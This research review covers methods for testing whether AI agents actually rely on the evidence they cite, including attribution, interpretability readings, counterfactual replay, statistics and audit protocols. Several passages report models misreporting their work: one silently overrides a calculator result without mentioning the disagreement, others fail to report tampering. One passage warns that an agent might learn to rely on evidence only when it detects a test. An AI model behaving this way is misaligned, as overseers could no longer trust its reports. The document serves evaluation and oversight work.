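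An evaluator can intervene on an agent's tool calls as well as on the sentences in its reasoning. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the steps responsible for an agent's failures on tasks that include arithmetic with a calculator and medical web searches. It needs a log that labels each step and records which earlier steps it depends on, because ordinary written reasoning has no clearly marked points for intervening. Such a log is much easier to keep for a calculator call than for a paragraph of reasoning.

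### Attribution scores

Feature attribution is an older way of explaining predictions. It scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. One common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values to divide credit among the parts. Another, LIME, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with audits of agent traces. They first trained models to decide whether a job advert was for an IT job, and checked whether the ranking of the most important words stayed the same when the input changed slightly. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

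Those figures measure stability, not correctness, so a method that always ranked the words alphabetically would score 1. The simple model was also an easy case because it adds up a weight for each word or pair of words, and anyone can read those weights directly.

For the agent tests, Chaduvula and colleagues used 50 airline service tasks and 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read each trace and flagged six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of a booking. In the airline tasks, it flagged lost state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and used SHAP to explain that model.

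They conclude that attribution can summarise which problems tend to accompany failure but cannot locate what went wrong in a particular run. The second conclusion follows from the experiment's design, because SHAP received only six yes-or-no flags for each run, not the tool results or the agent's steps. The experiment does not test whether attribution could identify the evidence behind an agent's decision.

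The flags also show why a high attribution score is poor evidence of a cause. Incorrect tool use was among the three most influential flags, yet GPT-5 found it more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that this flag captures minor errors that agents recover from. The sample is also small, and the reported rates imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but elsewhere the paper gives 28 and 22.

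To measure reliance, an evaluator would have to apply attribution to the agent's actual input when it chooses the dose and check the score that the 28 receives. Methods such as ContextCite can do this by deleting parts of the input and rerunning the model, but each deletion is a withholding intervention, so they have the same trouble with duplicated evidence. Other methods need no reruns because they read the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that attention is not in general a faithful explanation.

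### Ranking the agents in a team

Some systems divide a task among several agents, for example one that searches, one that calculates and one that writes the answer. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks such agents by their influence on the final output. It uses a method close to substitution, in which a language model rewrites one agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response to its input. The rest of the system then runs from that point.

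CAIR converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance between them. The main part of an agent's score is:

OC = FOC − AF × AOC

FOC is the change in the final output, AOC is the change made to the agent's own output, and AF is the share of agent steps still to run, including the current one. CAIR adds a measure of how far the edit changed which agents ran and in what order. In the main experiments, the output change has a weight of 0.6 and the change in order 0.4.

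The subtraction is meant to correct for the size of the edit, but it gives higher scores to agents that act late. Suppose four agents always run in the same order, and rewriting either the first or the last changes both that agent's output and the final output by 0.6. The first agent scores 0.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 0, and the last scores 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. Giloni and colleagues found that later agents in fixed sequences tend to rank higher. Their other ranking methods showed the same pattern, so the formula is probably not the only reason.

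In tests on 30 systems generated by a language model, CAIR's top agent matched the reference ranking's 76% of the time on average, compared with 16% for random choice. The match rate was only 35% when the agents ran in a fixed sequence. The reference ranking came from SHAP applied to a model trained to imitate the system, so it is itself an estimate. Agreement between the two rankings is mild evidence that both detect something real. Where they disagreed, people who compared them usually preferred CAIR's.

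To test workflow fidelity, an evaluator would need to adapt the method to compare decisions instead of texts, for the same reason as with Khanzadeh's similarity score. They would also need to add a rerun baseline, since two ordinary runs can word the same answer differently. When a new question arrives, CAIR reuses the ranking from the most similar question it has already analysed instead of testing the new one. This makes it fast, but the ranking is then a prediction about the current run.

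A prediction may be enough to decide which agents to check. In nine of the systems, Giloni and colleagues applied checks for toxic language only to the top-ranked half of the agents. This reduced running time by 28% compared with checking every agent, while the share of non-toxic outputs fell by 5%.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some interpretability methods try to translate these into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, the natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to write a description of a given activation.

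The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a case that closely matches the concern behind workflow fidelity. Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement. An autoencoder's description of the model's activation at that point suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was attending to its own result instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model contribute to an output, supported the same explanation.

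The trace alone shows that the model did not adopt the tool's number. The internal reading gives a reason, which involves a calculation that the model did silently and that an evaluator cannot withhold. Internal attribution might similarly help show which of two passages containing the same fact the model used. The evaluator would still need to check the attribution, for example by changing the activations linked to one passage.

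Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such readings help in general. CHIVE samples 30 responses to a prompt and flags an unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and counting how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

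The researchers turned each experiment into a question with a known answer. A second model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a described edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by 50 points or more, and as ineffective only if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

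The baseline predictor saw only the conversation. Each of the others could also call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. The table shows each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing would score about 0.5.

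| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for a model that reasons before answering, and with more tool calls.

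The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. Among 479 effective edits, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included that link for only three. Similarly, a description that mentions poor kidney function when the agent chooses the dose would not show whether the agent got the idea from the calculator or from the notes.

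The readings also made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had none. An evaluator who used the tool to judge reliance would therefore be more likely to wrongly conclude that an agent had ignored its evidence.

In one case from an earlier round, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor took xqc's fame as the explanation and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

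This null result covers only tools that read activations. The study excluded tools that change them, because intervening inside the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict, so patching and similar methods remain untested here. The behaviours were mostly simple mistakes or odd choices, and only about 9% of the prompts came from sources with system instructions or tools, so the results may not carry over to long agent runs. The same kinds of tool have helped in tests where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually there already. Retrieved passages and tool results are also in the prompt, so they may resemble the ordinary case.

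Anthropic uses these tools in its safety reports, often to make claims about what a model believed when it acted. In a post on the findings, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such claims often imply the model would have behaved differently without that belief. They advise treating causal claims based on the tools only as suggestive evidence, and checking them with interventions where possible.

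### Choosing what to test

Evaluators can still use an explanation to decide what to change. If the agent says it relied on the guideline, they can alter the guideline's threshold. If an interpretability method points to the patient's notes, they can edit the notes first.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a system that explains the decisions of programs trained to play a survival game and tests those explanations. A language model drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, and tests the doubtful ones by editing the state of the game and running the program again. For example, to test the claim that nearby iron led the program to make a pickaxe, the system removes the iron and checks whether the program still makes one. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

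Kim and colleagues scored the explanations by how often they led to a correct prediction of the program's action in an edited state. Across 41 scenarios, the score was 0.46 with these tests and 0.17 for the same system without them. When the language model reflected on its draft instead of using the tests, the score was 0.18. All three versions scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so a reader could not have identified the better explanations by their fluency. The comparison is good evidence that the gain came from running the program again, although the programs were not language models and even the tested explanations led to wrong predictions more than half the time.

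Evaluators may not need interpretability tools to come up with hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, including the ignored tool result, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For the ignored result, both models named the reported cause as their first guess in all ten attempts. For every behaviour, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, asking a model to list possible causes is an easy first step.

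Evaluators can also use predictions that take little compute to choose which interventions to run first. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 pieces of evidence from past runs and needs 20 reruns to test each one. Testing them all would take 20,000 reruns, while testing only the 100 predicted most likely to have been ignored would take 2,000. The saving may be small for short prompts, since a complete CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in model fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. It matters more for agents whose runs take many steps.

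The evaluator should also test a random sample of the remaining 900, because the 100 chosen cases can't be used to estimate how often the agent ignores its evidence overall, and because a predictor that reads only the trace will tend to miss influences that don't appear in it, such as a show's position in a list.

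## Running the checks in practice

After choosing which evidence to change, an evaluator still faces practical obstacles. The agent may decide differently even when its evidence stays the same, a rerun may issue the same refund twice, and outsiders may be unable to alter a commercial system's tool results. Most of these obstacles have remedies, but some remedies limit what the evaluator can conclude from the test.

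### Variation between runs

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured how much agents vary when they repeat the same task. The 2,957 recorded runs involved sorting compliance alerts or dealing with faulty financial data. In the data task, one agent made the same decision in every trial for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in every trial for only 26%.

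A stable decision may have little to do with the evidence. An earlier version of the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 chose to quarantine the data in 94% of cases and was right in 14%. An agent that nearly always gives the same answer will have a low rerun baseline whatever evidence it receives.

The paper has changed a good deal since January 2026. The first version reported a correlation of 0.45 between how consistently agents decided and how well they grounded their decisions in evidence, but this relied on reconstructed data. A revision with 4,705 measured runs reported a correlation of −0.11 between consistency and accuracy, which could easily be chance. It did not measure the use of evidence, because having people judge this would have cost too much, so it removed the support for the original claim without testing it. The October version covers two tasks and treats support from evidence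 as a separate question. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) explains that a third task, on investment portfolios, was dropped because its test data were inconsistent. It also warns that a defect in older records could insert a default decision when the software failed to read the model's answer, so some of the older stability figures are uncertain.

Khatchadourian ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 cases. Their decisions agreed across runs 94% to 95% of the time, but their tool calls, including inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and passed the problem to a person in all three runs. But in the first run it worded one lookup differently and found no history, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases.

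This case is a small accidental withholding test, since the agent made the same decision with and without the history. It also shows that when an evaluator reruns a whole task, the agent may find different evidence before the intervention begins. The evaluator could then mistake the effect of that difference for the effect of the intervention.

### How many runs one case needs

Suppose the agent recommends the lower dose in 90% of runs with the guideline and in 70% without it. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that fall (the power of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the guideline has no effect (the significance level). A standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is:

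n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.7, and p̄ is their average, 0.8. This gives:

n = [1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548]² / 0.04 ≈ 62

To test ten pieces of evidence against one shared baseline, the evaluator needs 11 conditions of 62 runs each, or 682 runs for a single patient. Ten tests also give ten chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the tests (a Bonferroni correction) raises the requirement to about 105 runs per condition, or 1,155 in total.

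The cost of the checks depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents for unwanted changes in behaviour, reports 7,605 trials for $227, or about 3 cents each, so 682 runs would cost about $20. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study in which models revise the software they use to play games, reports spending about $5,200 on 675 game evaluations and the accompanying coding work. At that rate, 682 runs would cost over $5,000.

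Large effects take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. If replacing the calculator's result lowered the rate from 90% to 15%, ten runs per condition would probably be enough to detect the drop. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement in benchmark score and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

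An evaluator can also use fewer runs by checking results as they arrive and stopping once they are clear, provided the stopping rule is fixed in advance. *AgentAssay* reports that its tests of this kind stopped after 22 trials on average and reduced costs by 78%. It also reports a 100% saving from analysing existing traces, but an evaluator can't measure reliance from traces alone.

Showing that an agent ignored its evidence takes more runs than showing that it used the evidence. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on agents that look for security weaknesses, warns that with few repeats a non-significant result may only reflect low statistical power. Suppose the agent recommends the lower dose about 90% of the time, both in 62 runs with the guideline and in 62 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the guideline's effect runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points. The evaluator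 should report that interval rather than state that there was no effect.

### What averaging saves and what it hides

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves in general can spread the runs across patients. Running the agent once with the guideline and once without it for each of 62 patients takes 124 runs. Testing each patient separately, with 124 runs for each, would take 7,688.

The average does not identify the patients for whom the guideline mattered. A fall from 90% to 70% could mean that the guideline has a modest effect on every patient's recommendation. It could also mean that the agent depends completely on the guideline for two patients in nine and ignores it for the rest, since 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2. In the second case, the hospital could look for what the affected patients have in common.

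Opposite effects in different cases can also cancel out in an average. Khatchadourian ran Qwen 2.5 7B eight times on each of 100 cases and measured how often its decisions agreed across runs and how often its tool paths did. The average difference between the two rates was zero. But in one case all eight decisions agreed and one path differed, while in another all eight paths agreed and one decision differed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly notes that averages over a dataset can understate instability in single cases.

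For estimating an average, adding cases often helps more than repeating the same ones. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 27 independent series of revisions were enough to detect an average change of about 6.4 to 6.7 points with 80% power. Even unlimited repeats of each series might lower the detectable change only to about 5.9 points, because the series differed so much from one another.

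A reasonable compromise is to run many cases a few times and then test the unusual ones in full. The evaluator should use new runs for the full tests, because some of those cases will have looked unusual only by chance.

### Storing results and simulating the environment

Live websites change, so an agent that repeats a search a week later may find different pages. Repeating an action is worse, since it could refund a customer twice or order the same drug again. The evaluator therefore has to store every tool result and return the stored copy when the agent repeats the call.

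Some methods repeat the tool calls instead. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives an agent the opening steps of an earlier run and repeats each tool call, so that the results reflect the current environment. This suits its purpose of testing whether parts of a successful or failed run steer the agent. In a test of reliance, though, the effects of any change in the environment would be hard to separate from those of the planted change. By contrast, *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets agents return to an earlier point and try again, restores previous tool results from the log.

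Stored results cover only the calls the agent made the first time. If it searches for something new after seeing altered evidence, the evaluator needs an environment that can respond. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built one that imitates the back office of an online shop, with tools for orders, refunds and stock. The same tool call in the same situation always returns the same result. To restore an earlier moment, the software repeats the recorded actions from the beginning and checks that every result matches exactly.

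Canale and Soulis use this environment to test whether one model can repair another's failed run. The repairing model chooses a step and a replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. As a control, the agent continues five times from its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so the repair gets no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. On 62 failed runs, the best score was 51.3 percentage points. An evaluator could use the same design to measure reliance by replacing a tool result instead of an action. The control would then serve as the rerun baseline for that exact point.

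A restored environment can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Saving that position as well eliminated the differences.

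The restored runs agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. An evaluator should instead compare an unaltered replay with the original run. This check may matter less when the evaluator records only final decisions, because every run in this experiment had the same final outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such faults change a language model's behaviour.

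Exact replay may be impossible when an outside company hosts the model, because the evaluator can't control all the randomness. The evaluator can still compare decision rates over repeated runs, which is what the definition of reliance requires.

### Restarting from the changed step or from the beginning

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) restarts a search agent from the step where a document arrived, keeping everything before that step from the log. It removes one of the ten documents from the search results and lets the agent continue. It repeats this for every document in every search, so an agent that searches six times needs 60 replays, even with one run per removal.

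Restarting saves work when the evidence arrives late. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis used averaged 66 steps. If a guideline arrives at step 50 of a 66-step run, each replay takes only 16 steps. Restarting also keeps the agent's earlier searches the same, which removes the variation that affected Claude Sonnet 5's lookup.

The result then applies only to an agent that has already taken those steps. If a hospital wants to know what would happen without its calculator, it should run the whole task without it, because the agent might gather different information from the beginning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make a similar point about events that have already changed the environment. If the agent has ordered the drug and the evaluator then edits the earlier kidney result, the agent faces an order it might never have placed with the edited result. To measure the total effect, the evaluator has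 to restart the task from a point before the result arrived.

A restart also keeps whatever the agent has already written, which can outweigh the evidence. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a checking model decided whether a banking agent could grant a referral after the offer had expired. It approved 18 of 20 requests when it could read the banking agent's reasoning and 1 of 20 when it could not. This was a single task, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input. Even so, the evaluator should restart the agent as soon as the evidence arrives, before the agent has written anything about it.

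Few studies of why agents fail use this kind of restart. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models review 41 such papers. One model found one paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. A practical approach would be to test many pieces of evidence by restarting, then rerun the whole task for the few that matter most.

### Making altered evidence believable

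An altered result can look odd, and the agent may respond to that instead of the content, though planted errors often seem to go unnoticed. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) summarises an experiment by Mittal that changed one tool result in otherwise successful runs. Most runs recovered, often without the agent acknowledging the error, and agents rarely noticed fluently written false evidence. The same paper cites work by Sun and colleagues in which strong models rejected faulty calculator results when the task was to detect them. Evaluators should therefore avoid hinting that a result may be false.

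Models' written reasoning also seldom shows that they suspect a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) placed hints about preferred answers either in the user's message or in a tool result. Across 15 models, the written reasoning treated the task as a test in 2.7% of cases when the hint was in the message and 0.9% when it was in the tool result. These figures are reassuring, but they don't include suspicions that the models left unwritten.

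A model may respond to tampering without mentioning it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in models' answers while the models were writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change, but they almost never reported the interference. When they did mention something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question. This test altered the models' own words, which may be easier to notice than an edited tool result. Still, it suggests that an agent not mentioning an edit is weak evidence that the edit seemed normal.

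A neutral edit serves as a control. The evaluator can change the kidney result from 28 to 27, using the same method as for the change to 85. If the change to 27 also affects the dose, the agent is probably responding to the editing itself. Formatting alone can affect decisions. Khatchadourian, for example, changed the layout of tool results without changing their content and counted the decisions that changed beyond the rerun baseline. This excess was about 8 percentage points larger for one checking model than for the other.

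Evaluators can also show clinicians a mixture of real and altered records and ask which ones were altered. If the clinicians can't tell, the edits are medically plausible, but the model might still detect small irregularities in spacing or file names that the clinicians missed.

### Getting access to tool results

An outside tester of a commercial system may see only its answer and a list of sources. She can edit the patient's notes or upload an altered guideline, but she can't change the result of a calculator that runs on the vendor's servers. If she edits the creatinine level in the notes and the dose changes, she won't know whether the agent used the calculator or based the dose directly on the notes.

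The best remedy is a test version of the system in which the evaluator controls the tools. If that isn't possible, the vendor could run a list of edits that the evaluator chose and return the trace of every run. The evaluator and vendor should agree on the list beforehand, so that the vendor can't leave out runs with unfavourable results.

The evaluator should also ask for a separate log from the software that ran the tools, because a trace can be incomplete without looking wrong. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the repeated records still matched one another perfectly. Checking for required tools caught 24 of the deletions, while comparing the records with a separate log of completed calls caught all 48.

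Readers of the published results need similar information. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, points out that the same reported score can rest on very different evidence, and proposes measuring whether others can reconstruct an evaluation from its records.

### Scoring free-text recommendations

A program can compare two doses more easily than two paragraphs of advice, so where possible the agent should end its answer with a few fixed fields, such as the drug, the dose, how often to give it, and whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Canale and Soulis avoid judges by comparing the final state of their simulated shop with the required refunds, stock changes and emails.

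Some recommendations won't fit into fields, so a person or a language model has to judge whether they differ in a way that matters clinically. Mistakes by this judge make effects look smaller. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of recommendations for the lower dose and mislabels 10% of the others as lower-dose. If the true rate of lower-dose recommendations is 90% in one condition and 70% in the other, the measured rates are 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 59%. The measured difference is 14 points instead of 20, and the evaluator needs about 179 runs per condition to detect it instead of 62.

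A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be wrong. Khatchadourian had two checking models apply explicit banking rules to each situation three times. One repeated its verdicts 98.7% of the time but matched the rules in only 54.5% of its decisions. The other repeated its verdicts 93.1% of the time and matched the rules in 82.6%. Evaluators should compare a judge's verdicts with those of experts on the same kind of recommendation. The experts shouldn't know which condition each recommendation came from, since they might otherwise look harder for differences after an intervention.

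### Training on the score

Developers could reward agents for workflow fidelity during training, but there is little evidence about what this would do. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a related method for coding agents. The method restarts a run at a chosen step, has the agent try a different action, and credits the original action with the difference in outcome. In one example, the original edit led to a successful fix and the alternative broke another feature, so the original edit received a credit of 1 − 0 = 1.

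This method rewards actions that produce working code, whether or not the agent relied on evidence to choose them. With only one alternative, the result also depends heavily on chance. In another example, the original edit failed because of a typo in an error message, and the alternative happened not to contain the typo.

A developer could adapt the method for training by changing a tool result and rewarding the agent only if it decides appropriately both before and after the change. But the agent might learn to recognise the developer's edits and rely on evidence only when it detects one, so the developer should test the trained agent with kinds of edits it never saw in training.

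### Whether human reviewers notice unused evidence

Hospitals and companies may expect a person to catch an agent that ignores its evidence. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 regular users of AI agents could review finished runs. The participants saw the instructions, the agent's progress and its output, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In half of the 46 sessions, they could also use a diagram of the agent's steps and how data passed between them.

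Participants judged the task correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). They also answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly with the diagram, compared with 57% without it. However, every run contained an error, and someone who distrusted everything would have judged the task correctly every time, so the study can't show whether the diagram makes people reject good work.

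One task tested directly for unused evidence. The agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet that already contained some of them. It read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates. None of the five participants without the diagram caught the error, and only two of the six with it did. The diagram showed no connection between reading the old reviews and adding the new ones, but most participants overlooked this.

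Participants did best when they compared different sources, for example by checking the output against the instructions. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, compared with 1 of the 10 where they checked only the output. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the comparison itself may not explain the whole difference.

This kind of diagram can show that data never reached a later step, but in the dose example it would probably have an arrow from the calculator to the recommendation in all three histories.

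### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how a system operated and identify risks. Once this duty takes effect, the logs could make runs easier to audit and replay. The Act does not require providers to change the evidence and check whether the decision changes, though they could use such interventions when testing against its accuracy and robustness requirements.

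In the United States, some decision-support software falls outside medical device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in guidance how it interprets this condition. Because the condition concerns what the professional can check, it is closer to asking whether the evidence supports a recommendation than whether the software relied on that evidence. An agent that reaches a decision first and finds reasons for it afterward might still satisfy it.

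Reproducing an agent's decisions helps an auditor, but it doesn't show whether the evidence had any effect on them. The earlier version of Khatchadourian's paper argues that reproducibility matters more for an audit than having the most accurate model, citing US banking guidance and the AI Act among its reasons. In the paper's own results, however, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its decision on all 50 compliance cases and was right on 38%, partly because it chose "investigate" for 76% of them.

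### A staged protocol

Given the resources each method requires, it seems sensible to check every run with a program, have people examine a sample, and save interventions for cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

The program checks each trace for whether the agent obtained the required facts before it acted, and whether those facts came from the right patient and the current guideline. It should return "pass", "fail" or "unknown", like the system described in *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026). If 9,300 of 10,000 runs pass, 200 fail and 500 are unknown, the hospital should report a pass rate between 93% and 98%. Leaving out the unknown runs would give a pass rate of about 98%, which is too high if missing records are more common in bad runs.

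The audit also has to confirm that the stored evidence belongs to the run. A common safeguard is a hash, a digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed. In tests on 48 copies of run records, Gao found 36 faults that hashes alone missed, such as records linked to the wrong run or task version. Hashes missed these faults because the files were intact, even though they were not valid evidence for the result.

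Next, reviewers check whether the cited sources support the recommendations in a random sample. If about 90% of 400 sampled recommendations have adequate support, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Reviewers should examine extra cases from any group where the agent acts without a doctor's approval, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

The hospital then chooses high-stakes cases that passed both checks, since cases that failed already need attention. For each one, a clinician identifies the decisive evidence, meaning a fact or result that would call for a different decision if it changed. The evaluator runs the agent with the original evidence, without it, and with a substitute that fits the rest of the record. If several sources contain the same fact, the evaluator removes or changes it in all of them.

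Running 20 cases ten times under each of three conditions takes 600 runs. That is enough to detect large effects, such as the fall from 90% to 15%, and the evaluator can add runs where the result is unclear. The evaluator should choose some of the 20 cases at random.

If the agent still recommends the lower dose after the calculator's result is changed to 85 and the notes are revised to match, the hospital has a specific fault to fix. It could require a pharmacist to approve these doses or have an ordinary program apply the guideline's threshold. It should also repeat the interventions whenever the model, a tool or the harness changes.
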